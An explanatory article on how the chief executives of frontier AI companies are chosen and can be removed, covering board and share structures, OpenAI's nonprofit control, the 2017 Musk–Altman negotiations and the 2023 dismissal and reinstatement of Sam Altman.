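# How the leaders of frontier AI companies are chosen and judged

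## How someone comes to run an AI company, and who can remove them

A frontier AI company trains, or has the funding to train, AI models at or near the most capable in the world. Its head, usually called the chief executive, has the last word on most of what the company builds, when it releases a model and how much it spends on making that model safe. In the United States, no public authority has to approve who gets the job. Founders, investors, boards and parent companies choose the person, and they also settle who can later remove them, often years in advance in the detailed terms of share documents.

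Six large companies matter most for this subject. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI are divisions of Google and Microsoft. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own models. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX.

| Company | Leader, December 2026 | How they got the post | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
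| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Co-founder; chief executive since 2019 | The company's board, whose members a nonprofit parent appoints and can replace |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Co-founder | The board; an independent trust elects four of its seven members |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Succeeded co-founder Demis Hassabis in August 2026 | Google's management |
| Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman | Hired in March 2024 with most of his start-up's staff | Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella |
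| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder | Formally the board, but he holds most of the votes that elect it |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Founder | Formally SpaceX's board, but he holds most of the votes that elect it |

Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence and became its chief executive in 2025. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Yann LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, with Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive, and Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in China out of his hedge fund. All four of these younger laboratories are private, and most of the agreements that determine who can remove their leaders are unpublished.

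### Three routes to the top

The most common way to become the head of an AI company is to found it. Founders appoint themselves, so nobody compares them with other candidates. Investors and researchers judge them afterwards, when deciding whether to fund or join the company. Amodei, for example, got his job as one of seven co-founders.

A parent company picks the head of its AI division much as it picks any other senior manager. Kavukcuoglu, a computer scientist who joined DeepMind in 2012, before Google owned it, has headed the laboratory since August, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The parent can also narrow a division head's job without removing them or holding a shareholder vote. In March 2026 Nadella put the consumer and commercial versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, under a former Snap executive, Jacob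 Andreou, and limited Suleyman's job to building frontier models, as GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure* reported. Suleyman kept his title and signed *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, the joint message to staff, as chief executive of Microsoft AI.

Some founders come to run AI work at a larger company because it buys their company or hires them. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis went on running it as a Google employee. He gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, in a restructuring that *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) linked to model delays and a string of high-profile departures. He stayed with the company, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026). Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and then a start-up called Inflection AI. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's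 team without buying the company outright, according to the consultancy SAMexpert's chronology of Microsoft's reorganisations. Founders who join a larger company in these ways gain its money and computers but lose the protection against removal that their own shares would have given them.

### Boards and votes

A company's board of directors hires the chief executive, sets their pay, can dismiss them by majority vote, and approves the company's largest decisions. Boards are small, and Anthropic's has seven members. Directors do not run the business from day to day, and most have other jobs and learn about it largely from the executives they supervise. Shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share, and usually choose from a list the board has drawn up, with one name for each seat.

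So a shareholder who wants to remove a chief executive has to do it by changing the directors. Anthropic's trust cannot fire the chief executive directly either. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but those directors would have to dismiss the chief executive.

How quickly shareholders can replace a board also depends on how often its directors stand for election. If all directors stand every year, a majority of shareholders can replace the whole board at one meeting. Some companies instead divide the board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a majority needs two annual meetings to win most of the seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that major US companies have largely moved to annual elections this century, which makes them more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic plans to move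 to staggered terms once most of its founders have left.

A company can issue more than one class of share, so votes need not match ownership. Suppose a founder holds 10 million supervoting shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the equity but has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 52.6%, which is enough to decide every election of directors alone.

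With ten votes a share, a founder keeps a majority only while holding more than one eleventh of all shares, about 9.1%. Selling shares or issuing many new ones can push the founder below that line. Anthropic's seven founders avoid this limit by together holding a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares exist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That share carries no vote on the directors whom the trust chooses.

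Unequal votes used to be rare. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, according to which 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Ritter also found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The founders who can insist on extra votes are likely to be those whose companies investors already want most, so this difference doesn't prove that protected founders run companies better.

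These arrangements now let companies raise money from the public without answering to it. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale, in November, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Buyers in both cases got a share of the profits but hardly any say over who is in charge. Anthropic's prospectus states that holders of the public shares generally cannot affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote".

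### Nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit can also control an AI company. It has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to a stated charitable purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a company called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace directors at any time.

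The OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's board through a special class of share, Class N, regardless of how much of the company it owns. At the reorganisation it held 26% of the equity. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion piece written with Orson Aguilar, points out that the Foundation could sell all of that stake and still choose the board. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state let the reorganisation go ahead, supports their point. It ties the power of appointment to the Class N shares alone, and only the Foundation's own board can decide to give those shares up.

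The company's board can dismiss Altman, and if it will not, the Foundation can replace the board's directors. But the two boards overlap heavily. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors who also sit on the company's board. Altman is on both. OpenAI says separate boards would fragment governance. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed much of the deal but argued that the power to hire and fire directors means little if those who hold it come to think like directors of the company. In September 2026, the Foundation added one more outsider, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who may attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

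The Foundation can remove directors, and Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can too. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the Foundation can fill the empty seats.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, US companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes this duty as balancing shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This corporate structure gives directors legal protection if they turn down a profitable product on safety grounds,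 but it does not require them to do so or affect who elects them. Only shareholders can sue directors for striking the balance badly.

OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can also halt the release of a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk limits. A chief executive can therefore be overruled on these questions and still keep the job.

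### What people judge a leader on

People who choose these leaders, or defend the choice, often cite persuasion, fundraising, business record and technical achievement. Persuasion is the ability to win over staff, investors and officials in speech and writing. Fundraising matters more than in most industries because AI companies' bills are so large. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing, at about $895.4 billion. A business record means companies built or sold and products shipped. Technical achievement means a person's own research or engineering, not what an organisation produced while that person ran it. The two are easy to confuse when the head of a laboratory speaks for all its work.

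Ownership can decide who runs a company, whatever the owner's merits, and it also signals commitment. Altman is unusual in holding no equity in OpenAI, while his co-founder Greg Brockman, the company's president, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, Altman now regrets turning equity down and has called the decision a "big trust-destroying thing", though he also argued that eleven years of work had shown his commitment well enough. Without shares, he has no shareholder votes to protect his position, so it depends on the board's confidence and on how hard he would be to replace.

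Leaders are also judged on honesty, meaning whether they tell directors, employees and the public the truth and keep their promises to them. Honesty bears directly on removal because directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know, and a misinformed board may never find out that it has grounds to act.

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three kinds of authority that people accept as rightful. Traditional authority rests on custom, as with a hereditary king. Legal authority rests on rules and belongs to an office, so people obey whoever holds it. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief that a particular person has extraordinary gifts. Later researchers use "charisma" more narrowly, for leadership that persuades through values, symbols and emotion rather than reward, rank or expertise. Weber meant these as pure types that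 mix in real life, as they do in AI companies. Kavukcuoglu's authority is mostly legal, because Google created the office and filled it. A founder with supervoting shares also has legal authority, but investors often agreed to those shares because they believed in the founder. Weber thought charismatic authority unstable, since it must turn into rules or custom to outlast the person. Anthropic's plan for electing directors after its founders have gone is an attempt to replace their personal authority with rules.

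Researchers separate leader emergence, which is being seen or picked as a leader, from leader effectiveness, which is how well the organisation does against its stated goals because of that leader. All six criteria can help someone emerge, but whether they predict effectiveness is a separate question, and it is hard to answer from single cases. After Kavukcuoglu took over, Google released four new versions of its Gemini models, and Business Standard, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that they had helped restore the company's standing. But the first came out within two months of his appointment, so much of the work must have been done under Hassabis, and Kavukcuoglu had already been at the laboratory for fourteen years. It is unclear how much credit each man deserves. Companies' stated goals also differ, and a company whose mission is to benefit humanity may do well by its investors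 and badly by its mission, or the reverse.

The choice of leader carries unusual weight because so much depends on the company's own judgement. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. In an essay published on 30 November and described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman, Brockman and the company wrote that the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This is the company's own account, and it did not quantify the disadvantage. A chief executive who cared less about the risk, or more about the lost weeks, could have argued for carrying on, and the directors described above would have had the power to overrule him.

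## How OpenAI chose its chief executive, 2015–2019

When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they named Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, but they did not name a chief executive. Altman and Musk both later wanted that job, and Altman got it in March 2019, a year after Musk left.

### Altman's record before OpenAI

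Altman dropped out of Stanford to found Loopt, whose phone app let people share their location with friends. In 2005 it was one of the first companies backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that gives new companies a little money and a few months of coaching in return for a small stake. Loopt raised more than $30 million from investors but never attracted a large audience, and the payments company Green Dot bought it in 2012 for about $43 million. That was not much more than investors had put in, so Loopt is weak evidence that Altman could build a successful business. It is better evidence that he could persuade people, since he raised a lot of money for a product few people used and then found a buyer.

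The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2023 that senior employees at Loopt, which Sam Altman ran, had twice urged its board to fire him for what they called deceptive and chaotic behaviour, but the board kept him.

In *A Fundraising Survival Guide* (2008), Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham wrote that if you parachuted Altman onto an island of cannibals, you would find him king five years later. Graham was writing about how to convince investors, and his point was that Altman could make them believe he would succeed with or without their money. In *Five Founders* (2009), Graham put Altman on a list with Steve Jobs and said he asked himself what Altman would do when he faced questions of strategy or ambition. Graham had watched Altman closely for years, as few of Altman's later judges had. But Y Combinator owned part of Loopt, which was still unproven, and Graham was praising Altman's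 manner and ambition when Altman had hardly any results.

In 2014 Graham made Altman president of Y Combinator. The appointment adds little evidence beyond the essays, because Graham made both judgements. The firm had already backed Airbnb and Dropbox, so Altman inherited most of its reputation. The job did give him contacts and resources, which he used to attract researchers and money to OpenAI. OpenAI began inside Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm, according to The Verge (2024). Early recruits were offered a 0.25% share in each batch of Y Combinator's start-ups and a salary of $175,000, which OpenAI raised by $100,000 the day after the launch. None of this was evidence of skill in AI research, in which Altman had no technical achievement of his own.

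### The founding plan

Oliver Habryka collected the founders' published correspondence on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In the first email, from May 2015, Altman proposed to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI". He wrote that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he suggested that five people govern the laboratory: Musk, himself, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would eventually find someone to run the team, who "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Musk agreed to all of it, but they did not keep to this plan.

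Musk brought money and fame. He wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He also offered to phone any recruit who wavered and said that securing recruits was his absolute top priority. The donations came to much less than the announced sum. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said it had raised under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others as a nonprofit.

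### The negotiation of 2017

In June and July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that progress now depended on the size and speed of experiments, and therefore on computing power. He wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought that under $10 billion of hardware might be enough for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Donations on that scale looked unlikely. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with the laboratory, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat top human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and that night Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

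The first proposal for a for-profit company split the shares equally between Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. Brockman testified that Musk refused, saying he could start another AI company with one tweet, Elizabeth Lopatto reported for The Verge. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* recounts Brockman's description of a meeting in late August. Musk had just given each co-founder a Tesla, which Brockman took as an attempt to win support against Altman, and Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla to give him in return. When the others refused to give Musk control, he said "I decline", seized the painting and asked when they would be leaving. Brockman gave this account under oath, but nine years later and as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit.

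Zilis sent Musk a summary of Brockman's and Sutskever's concerns on 28 August. Their one fixed demand was that no single person should end up with absolute control of AGI. Zilis thought they would accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he put in five to ten hours a week, but would want him to have less control if he gave less time. They also wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

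The talks resumed anyway, and by mid-September Musk had set out his terms:

- **Equity.** He wanted between 50% and 60% of the company, and Brockman and Zilis agreed in messages on 4 September that he seemed unlikely to move.
- **Board seats.** He would appoint four directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman.
- **The chief executive's post.** He told the others that he had to hold it so that everyone would know who was in charge.

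Musk presented his control as temporary. He wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. His four seats would be a quarter of a sixteen-member board, the smallest share he said he was comfortable with. But his rule required all but one of the existing directors to agree to each new one, so any two members of a board of seven could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board small and held their majority for as long as he liked. The same rule applied to removing directors, so the other three could not have voted his appointees out.

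Two days later Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., according to the registration cited by OpenAI (2024). Musk had invited Brockman and Sutskever to ask people who had worked closely with him for references. One of those people warned that he tended to vilify people who quit his companies, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). OpenAI's account mentions no similar check on Altman.

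On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to both candidates under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but that his terms gave him a path to absolute control of AGI. He had said he didn't want that control, but they wrote that he had shown in the talks how much it mattered to him, and they feared he would keep it once the company made real progress. They also rejected his argument that their freedom to quit was protection enough, because by then the company would matter more than any individual in it.

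Sutskever and Brockman had different doubts about Altman. They wrote that when they were stuck, he had always had an answer that "turned out to be deep and correct", and that he had stood his ground on control when they were ready to give way. But they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he was after. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed, and whether AGI was really his main motivation or a means to political goals. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years influence them.

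Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. They could either leave or continue with the nonprofit. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But on 22 September Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and wanted ten days away to decide how much he could work with them. So the negotiation ended without a for-profit company or a chief executive, and both candidates remained co-chairs.

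### The reasons each person gave

Several of the people involved explained themselves again at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, which a court dismissed because he had filed it too late. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports what Altman and Sutskever told the court. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Musk's testimony that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 talks.

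| Who gave the reason, and when | On Musk | On Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Sutskever, email, 2017 | For: the mission had its best chance with him. Against: he could keep absolute control | For: sound answers on structure, and a counterweight to Musk. Against: changing reasons for wanting the title, unclear motives |
| Musk, in the 2017 talks, as OpenAI recounts them | For himself: he deserved a majority, had suffered before from lacking full control, and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars | None recorded |
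| Musk, testimony, 2026 | None recorded | Against: he was losing confidence in him |
| Brockman, testimony, 2026 | Against: he did not know AI and would not spend the time to learn it | None recorded |
| Altman, testimony, 2026 | Against: nobody should control AGI alone, and Musk spoke of perhaps passing control to his children | None recorded |
| Sutskever, testimony, 2026 | For: early admiration for him as an entrepreneur. Against: the push for a controlling stake felt aggressive | None on the 2017 choice |

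The reasons from 2017 deserve more weight than the testimony, because the witnesses testified after Musk had founded a competitor and sued them. Brockman's claim that Musk would not spend the time has some support from August 2017, when Zilis listed Musk's hours among the unsettled questions. The joint email contains nothing like his claim that Musk "does not know AI." The published correspondence does not include Altman's argument for why he should be chief executive, only the complaint that it kept changing. Nobody in the 2017 emails based an argument on Loopt or Y Combinator's results. Brockman and Sutskever judged Musk and Altman mostly on how they behaved in the negotiation.

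### Who released the emails

Nearly all of this evidence became public through Musk's lawsuits, and each side picked what helped it. OpenAI released emails first, in March 2024, meant to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company and had wanted, in the founders' words as Gizmodo quoted them, "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO". Musk's lawyers filed many more that November, including "Honest Thoughts". OpenAI had presented a quarrel with Musk, but with the new emails Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* could point out that Brockman and Sutskever had also distrusted Altman.

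OpenAI published its second release on 13 December 2024, after Musk had asked a court to block its conversion (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says Musk Backed For-Profit Plan Before Trying to Stop It*, 2024). It printed "Honest Thoughts" in full, but its commentary quoted only the passages about Musk. OpenAI left out Zilis's summary of 28 August, in which Brockman and Sutskever seemed ready to give Musk nearly full control for a time, and her report that Altman had lost trust in them. Both had already become public through the court filings.

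In January 2026 the court unsealed Brockman's private notes. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's fear that it would be "a lie" to commit to the nonprofit and set up a for-profit company three months later. They also quoted Musk as wanting OpenAI to stay an essentially philanthropic endeavour. On 16 January OpenAI published longer extracts, which show Musk talking in the same sentence about moving from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation. They also show that Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions, which OpenAI says they never did. In the most awkward entry, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion and whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI had no comment on that entry.

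### Musk leaves and Altman takes the title

After September Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff if they left, but they didn't accept. By 6 November Brockman was writing in his notes that the true answer was "we want him out", and he and Sutskever considered removing Musk from the board. According to the notes, Altman wanted Musk to stay and wanted to avoid a fight. He also told Brockman and Sutskever that if the nonprofit would not make them happy, they should work out a for-profit company. Sutskever felt it would be wrong to expel Musk, and they did not remove him.

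A disagreement over funding then settled the matter. In January 2018 Musk first backed and then rejected a plan to raise $10 billion by selling digital tokens. Altman had passed on the safety team's worries about the plan. On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Brockman replied that evening that the best future would come from expanding OpenAI itself. An hour later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, suggested to Musk that OpenAI be attached to Tesla and use the carmaker's revenue to pay for research. Musk called this the only path that could hope to compete with Google, but OpenAI says its team did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board on 20 February 2018, telling staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In OpenAI's account, he wished the others well but didn't think they could succeed.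 Altman testified that Musk had abandoned them, while Musk says he stopped funding the company in response to deceptive conduct, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

By March 2018 Altman was considering another way to raise money, which was to let a few large companies invest for a return capped at 50 times their stake. A year later this had become OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that the nonprofit controlled. It limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money, and the investors Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla led that round. On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a summary of the plan that included the line "We made Greg chairman and me CEO of the new entity." Musk, the only person who had competed with Altman for the post, had left a year earlier. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains no job description,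 list of candidates or record of a vote.

Altman left the presidency of Y Combinator that same month. Graham denied in 2024 that the firm had fired Altman. He said its leaders had told Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI once he was going to run a for-profit company, and would have been content with either choice. On paper, Altman was easy to remove from his new position. He held no shares, and the nonprofit's eight-member board, made up of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and five outsiders, controlled the company.

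### The first Microsoft investment

Altman had dealt with Microsoft before. In September 2016 he brought Musk an offer from Microsoft of $60 million of computing for $10 million, if OpenAI would promote the company's products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. Altman answered that Microsoft had already agreed to drop that condition. Within days Microsoft was offering $50 million of computing without it, and either side could end the deal at any time.

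The larger deal took over a year. The journalist Karen Hao reconstructed it in her book *Empire of AI* from interviews with about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. China Entrepreneur magazine's *How did a CEO dismissed for "lack of trust" return to the board?* (2026) summarises her account. Altman began courting Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in 2018. Several Microsoft executives agreed to an initial investment, but co-founder Bill Gates resisted, unimpressed by OpenAI's demonstrations of its game-playing AI and a robotic hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them.

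GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, could write some summaries and only just answer questions. OpenAI's researchers trained a larger model on more data with Bill Gates in mind, and in April 2019 a small team flew to Seattle for what staff called the "Gates demo". The demo impressed him, and the deal with Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft also had its own reason to invest. Its chief technology officer had written to Gates that he was very worried because the company was behind Google in language models and computing infrastructure and might need years to catch up. On 22 July Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

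Altman also had to persuade his own staff. He told them that Microsoft shared OpenAI's values, that the lab had made almost no compromises, and that its commercial obligations were loose. Some researchers around Dario Amodei later concluded that Microsoft had got more access to the technology than Altman had described. This was one of their grievances before they left to found Anthropic.

### Why Altman?

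Altman's skill at raising money, the usual explanation for his rise, accounts for events in 2019 better than those in 2017, when Musk was the better-proven fundraiser. In November 2017 Musk told Brockman that he had supplied 70% of OpenAI's cash and could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week. Brockman thought that raising the money without Musk would prove they could beat him "even at something he's great at". If Brockman and Sutskever had cared only about money, they would have accepted Musk's terms.

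Distrust of Musk, based mostly on the terms he proposed, explains that refusal much better. Lopatto and Field reported from the trial that in September 2017 Zilis complained to Birchall about how firmly Brockman and Sutskever held that neither Musk nor anyone else should have control. The two also had their own interests in refusing. Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). In his deposition, excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026), he admitted that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive. But he and Sutskever had offered in writing to give up their equity if Musk would give up the path to absolute control, so money was probably not the main reason.

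It is harder to show that the two scientists preferred Altman. In 2017 they valued having both men there to check each other, and they wrote that they were much worse at standing up to Musk than Altman was. After Musk left, nobody remained to check Altman. Altman had also told them in November that he cared most about their being motivated and undistracted. That may have been loyalty or good tactics, and the notes fit either reading.

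Altman could use the team's results to attract investors. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that he and Sutskever had convinced reputable people that AGI could arrive within ten years, and that those people were very keen to invest. Gates stayed unconvinced through months of efforts to persuade him, but changed his mind after seeing a better language model. Altman kept Microsoft interested, designed a company it could invest in and negotiated terms that his staff would accept. He was already chief executive when the team flew to Seattle.

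## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back

On Friday 17 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, the company's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The following Tuesday it agreed to take him back.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman because the nonprofit's board still controlled the company, and neither investors nor staff had a vote on its decisions. The board had six members by then, two fewer than in 2019. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These outsiders held no equity, as the board stated in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), so a fall in the company's value would have cost them nothing. They needed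 four votes for a majority, so they could not act without one of the three insiders.

Sutskever joined them. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The balance of the board shifted when several directors left in quick succession, each for their own reasons.

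### Sutskever's memos and Murati's complaints

Sutskever talked to the three outsiders about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page document and sent it only to those three. Because he feared a leak, he used a type of email that disappears after reading. He kept the document from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

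Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had already complained to Altman himself. In a September 2022 memo, which The Standard quotes from the trial evidence, she told him that constant panic about projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn", and that in practice the company's approach was "do-everything and do it fast". The memo is useful evidence because she wrote it a year before the crisis and for Altman alone. But the quoted passages describe bad management and don't accuse him of lying.

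The episodes in Sutskever's document differ a lot in strength:

- Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever knew about this at first hand, at least for his own side of it.
- Altman misreported to Murati what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about sending a model, GPT-4 Turbo, to OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever had this only from Murati. He admitted under oath that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.
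- Altman neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's conditions for staying, which according to the document included running all research and having Brockman fired. This is a complaint about indecision. Sutskever said he didn't know the conditions precisely, though he thought Altman should have refused them outright.
- Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He never checked it with Lightcap, and Paul Graham has since denied that the firm fired Altman.

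Sutskever did not speak to Kwon, Lightcap or several other people whom the document named as witnesses, and said the idea hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested people for the directors to talk to, but didn't know whether they had. By 2025 he thought second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. But he did not withdraw the accusation, and said he had learned no facts that changed his view.

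In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Within weeks he voted with her to dismiss Altman. Toner testified that the dismissal began with Sutskever approaching her, and that the directors had no single cause in mind. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight.

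### From 17 to 29 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no example. It named Murati interim chief executive and promised a formal search for a permanent one. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive reporting to the new chief executive. He resigned within hours.

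On Saturday 18 November, Murati and other executives pressed for Altman's return. At a meeting whose exact day is unclear, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that this wasn't one of them.

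On the same day or on Sunday, the directors, who had just promised a formal search for a successor, considered putting OpenAI under the management of its rival Anthropic. For a few hours they discussed no other candidate. Sutskever recalled that either Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, with a proposal that the companies merge and Anthropic take over the leadership. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, also an Anthropic co-founder, joined a call with the board. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever couldn't recall.

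On Sunday 19 November, Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. That night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati, who had led the company for two days. Microsoft then committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new AI research subsidiary.

On Monday 20 November, employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They said they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. About 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board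 resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people with direct knowledge of the matter cited in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The Associated Press had a copy of the letter but couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

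Sutskever was among the signatories. He wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. Investors looked at ways to sue the board, and one of them, Vinod Khosla, called on Shear to quit. Nadella said he would back Altman at either company.

On Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Shear had threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

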